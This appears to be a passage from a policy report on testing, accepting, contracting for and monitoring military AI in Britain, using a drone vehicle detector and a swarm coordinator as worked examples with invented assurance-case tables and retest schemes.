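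The supervisor therefore has to base confidence in the coordinator on other evidence, starting with its track record in similar conditions. If the swarm met its target in 38 of 40 woodland missions, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 83% to 99%, provided that the missions were independent and the software has not changed. One supervisor may see only a few such missions, so the army should combine records from all its units. The record should include failures discovered later, such as a vehicle that another unit found in an area the swarm had supposedly searched.

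A track record describes past missions, so the supervisor also needs warnings about the present one. The software could report that it has lost contact with six drones, or that the swarm is larger than any in its tests. Testers have to measure how often such warnings fail to appear and how often they appear for no reason.

Finally, the screen should show the supervisor the system's limits. A map could show which ground the drones have and haven't searched, and where the safety monitor will turn them back. The supervisor still can't judge whether the plan is the best one, but can see that the drones haven't searched the eastern wood and send a patrol there.

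The coordinator's data may also lack something the supervisor knows, such as the location of a friendly patrol. The supervisor is then justified in overruling the plan, even though they could not have written a better one. Project teams should therefore specify which decisions supervisors can overrule and on what grounds. The Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of how functions are divided between people and AI, to ensure that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them.

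### Do explanations fill the gap?

Many developers hope that explanations will let people judge outputs they could not otherwise assess, and the Ministry of Defence wants interfaces that help users understand a system's behaviour. The Israeli experiments offer some support for this approach. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between their willingness to act on AI and on human intelligence disappeared. According to the abstract, they also evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

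Making people more willing to accept an output helps only if the output is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people who saw explanations sometimes deferred blindly to the AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review encouraged users to check outputs independently.

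Testers can find out what an explanation does by showing users right and wrong outputs with and without it. These invented results start from the earlier pair:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Pair's score | Mistakes accepted per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 6 |
| Persuasive | 99% | 20% | 91.1% | 8 |
| Easy to check | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 3 |

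The persuasive explanation raises the score and would probably do well in a satisfaction survey, but users accept a third more mistakes with it than with no explanation. If those mistakes could kill people, the army may be better off without the explanation.

An explanation of a swarm's plan helps most when it includes a fact that the supervisor can check. If the coordinator avoids a valley because its data show an air-defence launcher there, an officer who knows that artillery destroyed the launcher an hour ago can correct the data. An explanation that the plan "maximises expected coverage" gives the officer nothing to check. Explanations can therefore expose some false assumptions, but the supervisor still has to rely on the system's track record to judge the quality of the plan itself. The experiments described here involved identifying aircraft, answering questions and deciding whether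 to shoot. People can do all of these tasks themselves, so the experiments are weak evidence about how well explanations would work for a swarm.

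## What should a contract owner see before and after acceptance?

Even hundreds of pages of test results from a supplier can leave the contract owner unsure whether the detector meets its requirements. The owner also needs an explanation of which result supports which requirement, why, and where evidence is missing. Engineers provide this in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which evidence supports the lower claims, which in turn support a single top claim. Most assurance cases concern safety, security or reliability, but the same structure suits a functional requirement such as finding vehicles.

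### An assurance case for the drone detector

The top claim has to be narrow enough to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the claim identify the versions, the tasks, the operating domain, who holds authority, the required performance and the acceptable risk. For the detector, the claim might read: "Version 3.2, at its fixed threshold on the named camera and computer, meets the contract's pass marks over farmland and woodland in daylight, with a trained operator checking every alert."

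The lower claims and evidence below are invented, but the pass marks come from the requirement written earlier.

| Claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 90% of vehicles | Found 544 of 570 on 57 flights (95%) | No flights between October and April |
| Finds at least 80% of each class in each terrain | Passed in nine of ten combinations | Missed 12 of 57 air-defence launchers in woodland |
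| Raises at most six false alarms an hour | 80 in 20 hours of ordinary footage | Little footage near villages |
| Warns the operator outside its domain | Warned in all 59 trials in fog and darkness | Snow trials in simulation only |
| Operators use the alerts well | 24 operators accepted 98% of correct alerts and rejected 65% of false ones | No shift longer than two hours |
| The delivered software is the tested software | Digital fingerprints of the weights match | None known |

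The table still lacks the argument, meaning the reasons each result supports its claim. For the top row, the argument is that an independent team chose the ground, the supplier never saw the footage, and trackers recorded where every vehicle stood. After correction for vehicles that shared a flight, the 95% confidence interval is about 92% to 98%, entirely above the pass mark. If the supplier turned out to have trained the network on video of the same woods, the score would still be 544 out of 570 but would support the claim much less.

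The case should also list its assumptions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to an AI model of British airspace, treats assumptions and justifications as separate elements, alongside claims and evidence. One assumption here might be that the enemy uses the same types of camouflage net as the testers. Several rows can also depend on the same assumption. If all the test video came from one well-maintained camera, a worn lens in service would weaken the evidence in most rows of the table.

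An assurance case can look complete when it isn't. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case left about 40% of its hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A contract owner should therefore read the column of gaps first, and pay someone independent to look for more.

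Reviewers may disagree about an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions in which a main concern was the lack of objective criteria for judging one. A reviewer also needs to know safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may want to hide the parts of the argument that reveal how their product works. The owner can at least ask two reviewers to write down their verdicts before they confer.

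### The case for the swarm coordinator

The detector's assurance case could include a comparison with analysts, and a sceptical officer could watch the video and count the misses. Neither check is possible for the swarm coordinator, so its assurance case has to justify the pass mark as well as the results.

In the earlier example, the detector found 90% of the vehicles a drone passed over, so finding 80% of all vehicles in time meant getting a drone over 89% of them. That 90% is now an assumption in the coordinator's case. If the detector finds only 85% in winter, the coordinator has to get a drone over 94% of vehicles, and test results that used to support its claim no longer do. The people who maintain the two cases therefore have to tell each other about every change.

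| Claim | Invented evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones pass over 89% of vehicles in time, even after four of 20 are lost | 90% on average in 400 simulated missions | The simulator has better radio links than the field |
| The coordinator beats fixed strips | 90% against 74% in the same simulator | The same fault |
| No plan could do much better | A calculated limit of 96% | Vehicles may cluster along roads |
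| Irrelevant details don't spoil plans | Rotating the map changed coverage in 2% of simulated scenarios | Bad plans can be consistent |
| Drones stay inside the boundary | Analysis of the safety monitor, plus live flights | False satellite positions |
| The simulator resembles the field | Average coverage matched in 30 live missions | No mission with enemy jamming |

Three of these rows use the simulator, so they depend on the last row. If coverage varies by about five percentage points from mission to mission, 30 live missions measure the average to within about two points, which is enough to show whether the simulator badly overstates coverage in ordinary conditions. Extra money would be better spent on live flights with jamming than on another 4,000 simulated missions. Britain is building somewhere to gather both live and simulated evidence. Defence Online (2026) reports that Dstl's Software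 Defined Swarms programme, announced in February, combines simulation with live flights of ground-launched drones.

### What the contract must secure

A contract owner who discovers after signature that information is missing may have no right to obtain it. JSP 936 only partly addresses this problem, because it separates what projects "must" do from what they "should" do. In paragraphs 198 to 202, the Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in bought AI as in its own, proof of the supplier's competence, and records of where the data came from. But paragraph 203 only recommends that contracts "consider" access to data, algorithms and models, so a project could comply without securing that access.

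The contract should state that the buyer holds the acceptance footage and the supplier never receives it. If a supplier's engineer accidentally sees the footage, for example during a demonstration, the testers will need new flights, so the contract should also state who pays for them.

The supplier paragraphs of JSP 936 give the buyer no explicit right to run tests, so the contract should let the ministry, or a tester it appoints, run the delivered weights on its own computers whenever it likes and show the results to users. Suppliers worry, with some reason, that a rival will get a copy of their model. A secure test site and a ban on copying address most of that worry without giving the supplier control over the tests.

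Ownership is harder to settle because the ministry's standard contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and CSIS found that they were not designed for AI. Its brief, by Di Cooke, proposes separate rights for training data, model weights, evaluation data, operational data and configuration files. If a contract doesn't cover operational data, such as the army's own drone footage, the supplier may be free to use it to train a product for other customers. Full ownership of everything would be expensive and could drive away small companies whose main asset is their model, so CSIS suggests matching the rights to the needs of the mission.

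Rights are of little use if the supplier goes bankrupt or refuses to cooperate. CSIS recommends escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the weights and training data and releases them to the ministry if that happens. It also recommends minimum notice before a supplier withdraws a service, and tools for moving the model to another provider. The ministry should test the escrow copy in advance by asking another team to rebuild the detector from it. Otherwise it may not discover until an emergency that the copy is incomplete, for example because half the images have no labels.

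Few suppliers build everything themselves. The Ministry of Defence already requires suppliers to justify their use of third-party software. CSIS also wants them to be required to name the underlying models, the components and the countries that host the computing, both when the contract is awarded and after any material change. If the detector were built on a foreign company's model and that company's government restricted exports, the army could be unable to update the detector during a war.

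Suppliers may also restrict how customers use their products. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* describes a fictional dispute over a tool for sorting sensor data, whose terms forbid using it to select lethal targets. A contractor connects the tool to another system, its output contributes to a decision about where to send a drone, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone broke the terms. The supplier has a contractual right to suspend the service. If a ministry accepts such a right, its system can pass every test and still be unavailable. The contract owner therefore needs to settle which uses are forbidden, and who decides borderline cases, before soldiers depend on the system.

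### When the system passes most of the test

The detector in the table passed everything except launchers in woodland. Without a rule agreed beforehand, the supplier will call this a success with one small exception, while the helicopter crews will call it a failure. The Ministry of Defence's tolerance for some wrong outputs, in paragraph 207, doesn't settle the matter, because each project has to decide which outcomes are acceptable. A contract might include these invented terms:

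| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| All pass marks met | Acceptance and full payment |
| One or two class-and-terrain minimums missed | Acceptance for restricted use; 20% of the price withheld; one retest on new footage within six months |
| Overall detection or false-alarm mark missed | No acceptance; one retest at the supplier's expense |
| Warnings outside the domain missed | Trials only, with no operational use |

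The number of retests needs a limit. A second attempt at the 57-vehicle test raises the chance of passing from 9.3% to about 18% for a detector just under the 80% minimum.

Restricted use works only if users can follow the restriction. An operator can see that the drone is over woodland but doesn't know whether a launcher is there, so they can't act on "do not rely on the detector for launchers in woodland". The restriction should instead tell commanders that an empty screen over woodland does not mean that helicopters can cross it. If the army cannot accept that limit, meeting the minimum for launchers should have been a condition of any acceptance.

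Options such as partial acceptance have to be in the original contract. Hogan Lovells points out that public procurement rules often limit later changes, so an owner who adds such an option later may face a challenge from the losing bidders.

### What the AI Model Arena settles

Britain's AI Model Arena gives owners some evidence before they sign a contract. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it in November 2025 as a pilot built with the British company Advai, and it went live in March 2026. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Advai's account, *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), describes reliability as consistent behaviour under normal conditions, robustness as consistency in edge cases, and security as consistency under attack.

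Suppliers had to register on both the Arena and the Commercial X Dynamic Market, the Ministry of Defence's list of approved bidders for experimental technology, to enter the September competition for the drone detector. The competition has a listed value of £2.5 million. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and the platform runs the same tests on all of them. The ministry sees the results on a dashboard with rankings, and suppliers get feedback.

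Giving every model the same tests is much better than choosing between brochures, because suppliers cannot choose flattering footage and the ministry can drop weak or fragile models before paying for any flights. Fawcett writes that the Arena evaluates up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. That is plausible for automatic tests of submitted models, but Advai sells the platform and gives no figures to support the comparison.

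A high ranking is far from enough to justify acceptance. The model may run on the Arena's computers instead of the drone's, without the drone's vibrating camera or a tired operator, and the best of many entrants usually owes part of its score to luck. The Defence AI Centre describes the Arena as a way to sort candidates before fuller testing and deployment. According to the same announcement, the approach will ultimately deliver "the same insight as more intensive review techniques". That seems too optimistic for anything that depends on users, hardware or connections to other systems. In the detector's assurance case, an Arena score would be useful early evidence for the detection claims but would provide no evidence about the operators.

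CSIS would like the Arena to have permanent funding, a published plan of future competitions and a defined process for using its results in monitoring after delivery. The last would help owners most, since they could compare later versions against a score from a known test. The Arena's approach suits detectors better than coordinators. Testing a coordinator requires a simulated world that responds to each of its decisions, so the quality of the test would depend on the quality of the simulation.

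### The gap between policy and practice

Many of the terms above appear in official policy, but an owner may struggle to find them or turn them into a clause. Lugo and Davis compared their hypothetical AI programme, a system that recommends targets, with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The American software-buying rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the AI system, they gave explicit support only for testing, and partial support for data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep, and human oversight.

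No document clearly requires a programme to record which data, training settings and weights went into each release. If the targeting system began to make strange recommendations, the team might lack the traceability needed to tell a software bug from poisoned training data, or to go back to the last good version. Lugo and Davis also warn that teams could treat a major change to a model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs. One person made all the judgements about the rules, and the study covers only planning, so it identifies likely problems but doesn't show how often they occur in real programmes.

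Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow studied the British directive, JSP 936, in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026). According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a summary of their work, they identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, interaction between people and AI, and ethics. They concluded that the directive is a sound foundation but that projects need better methods, guidance and organisational skills to apply it. The ministry more or less agrees. In its cover note, it calls the directive an "aiming point" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

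The European Defence Agency white paper of May 2025 covers what happens after delivery. It recommends moving towards runtime assurance, which means checks that run while the system is in use, and better ways to approve small changes. According to CSIS, the paper reasons that military AI needs updates faster than anyone can repeat a full qualification.

All three works study documents or collect expert opinion. None compares projects that followed the rules closely with projects that didn't, so nobody yet knows how much following the rules improves the resulting systems. The works do agree that the owner has to supply the numbers for general duties such as monitoring "at an appropriate rate".

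### Speed against rigour

Pressure to move faster is strong. In June 2026 the British government created the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which sponsors the drone competition. It has £100 million and reports directly to the head of the armed forces, according to *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment* adds that the taskforce is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls. Coulter, a reporter at the technology news site Sifted, found that some founders and investors still doubted the ministry could buy quickly enough.

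They have a case, because contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS, and in that time an enemy would have changed its vehicles, camouflage and tactics several times. The government also argues, in *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, that uncrewed systems reduce the risk to soldiers' lives. If so, every month of delay leaves soldiers at greater risk, and test reports don't count the resulting casualties.

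The case for rigour is that soldiers also suffer when a product doesn't work. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that attack drones from the start-up Stark had missed their targets in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. A drone with a true hit rate of 90% would miss all four targets in about one in 10,000 such trials. Four misses are still compatible with a true hit rate as high as 53%, and the airframe or radio link can cause a miss as easily as the software can, so the result is a poor guide to how good the drone could become. Developers also need to crash drones to learn. But four attempts were enough to show that the product was not ready.

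Testing causes little of the delay, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. At three flights a day, the 57 flights in the detector's assurance case take 19 flying days. That fits within the ministry's new three-month route for software and AI if somebody has booked the range and vehicles beforehand. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists uncertainty about testing and assurance among the reasons the Pentagon adopts AI slowly. An owner who knows in advance what evidence will be enough can decide on the day it arrives.

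However, there may be too few people to do the work. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that supply of and demand for independent assurance services are both limited. CSIS proposes that the ministry buy testing directly from accredited companies, separately from the AI, which would create some demand.

A nineteen-day acceptance test becomes a serious obstacle once the detector is in service and needs frequent updates, because no army can repeat the whole test as quickly as updates can arrive. Dstl's ANVIL drone-vision system, for example, can adapt to new targets within 24 hours, according to *Developing drone technology for future warfare*.

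### Monitoring when the truth arrives late or never

The Ministry of Defence requires projects to monitor both the operating environment and the AI's performance. The environment is easier to monitor because software can record height, light and terrain, and can report, for example, that a third of last month's flights took place in heavier rain than any of the tests.

Performance is harder to monitor because it requires ground truth. An operator who checks an alert can usually tell within a minute whether it was a false alarm, such as a tractor. But the detector sends no alert for a tank it misses, so the army may learn about that tank from a patrol the next day, or never. Service records therefore give a fairly good measure of precision but hardly any information about the detection rate. A detector that starts missing more tanks can even seem to improve, because it also raises fewer false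 alarms.

Analysts can watch a random sample of footage that produced no alerts, although they will miss some of the same well-hidden vehicles that the detector missed. The army can also park its own vehicles under the drones' outward routes. If 30 missions a month each pass over two such vehicles, the army gets 60 results with known answers and needs no extra flights. Suppose the contract calls for an investigation whenever the detector misses seven or more of the 60. If its true detection rate is still 95%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of months. If the rate has fallen to 85%, there will be an investigation in about 82% of months. These figures assume nearly independent results, so soldiers need to move the vehicles between missions and cover some of them with nets.

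Developers should be careful about retraining the detector on its own alerts. Those alerts don't include vehicles it missed, so each new version learns more about the vehicles it could already find.

The army can do part of the monitoring of the swarm coordinator without knowing anything about the enemy, by comparing the coverage the software predicted with the ground the drones' cameras saw. If the difference grows, the wind, the batteries or the radio links have changed. The Ministry of Defence also recommends extra expert checks on outputs that support risky decisions. Experts usually can't judge swarm plans, so those checks have to rely on rules and simulation.

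### Updates and retests

The Ministry of Defence requires regression tests, which are tests of existing behaviour, after every update. These can be quick for the detector because the testers have recordings of all 570 vehicles, and a computer can replay them overnight.

Suppose a new version finds 15 of the 26 vehicles that the old one missed, but misses nine that the old one found. The number found rises from 544 to 550, and the supplier reports an improvement. But suppose eight of the nine new misses are self-propelled guns in woodland. The old version missed one of the 57 guns in that group, while the new version misses nine, and the contract allows seven. A regression test should therefore report gains and losses separately for each class and terrain.

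Replays have limits too. Developers gradually adapt to any fixed set of recordings, and old video cannot test a new camera. The amount of retesting should depend on the change, as in this invented scheme:

| Change | Retest before full use |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new footage from the same domain | Overnight replay, plus 12 new flights |
| New class of vehicle | The same, plus 57 vehicles of that class in each terrain |
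| New camera or onboard computer | New flights in every terrain; replay only as a first check |
| New season or terrain | All detection and false-alarm tests in the new conditions |
| New network design | The whole acceptance test |

CSIS similarly distinguishes routine updates, such as retraining within the same domain, from material changes, such as a new design, domain or level of risk. But a retrained network may behave very differently even if the update looks routine to the engineers, so it is safer to base the choice of test on the replay results. If the new version misses more than an agreed number of vehicles that the old one found, it should go through the longer test, however small the change in the data was.

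An urgent update could go to one unit right after the overnight replay, with a warning to its operators, while the 12 flights take place. The army should keep the old version ready so it can switch back if the new one performs poorly. Lugo and Davis note that a 2025 White House memorandum on buying AI supports contract terms for such rollbacks, test data that the buyer controls, and standards that each new version must meet before use.

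CSIS recommends that the contract list the triggers for an update, such as falling performance, incident reports from operators, a change in the operating environment or a new policy, and name the person who decides when one is due. It proposes that the responsible AI senior officer decide on routine retraining. Every major part of the Ministry of Defence has nominated one, according to its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). One officer can't realistically decide on a new version every night, so the contract should also set a default for when no decision arrives.

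### Expiry dates and the bill

Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. It argues that because AI agents can change in service without a new software version, their assurance cases should also track events that invalidate the evidence. An expiry date is a cruder safeguard, but it works even when nobody notices a change.

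Evidence goes out of date at different rates. Results against the enemy's camouflage might expire after six months, and the operator trial after two years, when many of the trained operators will have moved on. The analysis of the safety monitor's code stays valid until someone changes the code or the equipment around it. A strict expiry date could take a useful detector out of service in the middle of a campaign, so expired evidence should lead to a warning and tighter limits on use, unless that evidence concerns safety.

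If each flight costs £5,000, the 57-flight test costs £285,000. Repeating it for four updates a year would cost £1.14 million, nearly half the listed value of the September competition. Using an overnight replay and 12 flights for each update instead would cost about £240,000 a year. CSIS wants contracts to include a protected budget for monitoring, evaluation and retraining from the start, because otherwise this work depends on goodwill.

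A fair split would charge each retest to whoever made it necessary. The supplier would pay when its own update fails or when it replaces a component for its own convenience. The ministry would pay when it sends the detector to a new region or when the enemy changes its camouflage, since no supplier can price that risk sensibly. The parties will argue over drift without an obvious cause, so they could share the cost of investigating it, up to a yearly limit. If the supplier had to pay for every investigation, it would have a good reason to want fewer checks with parked vehicles.
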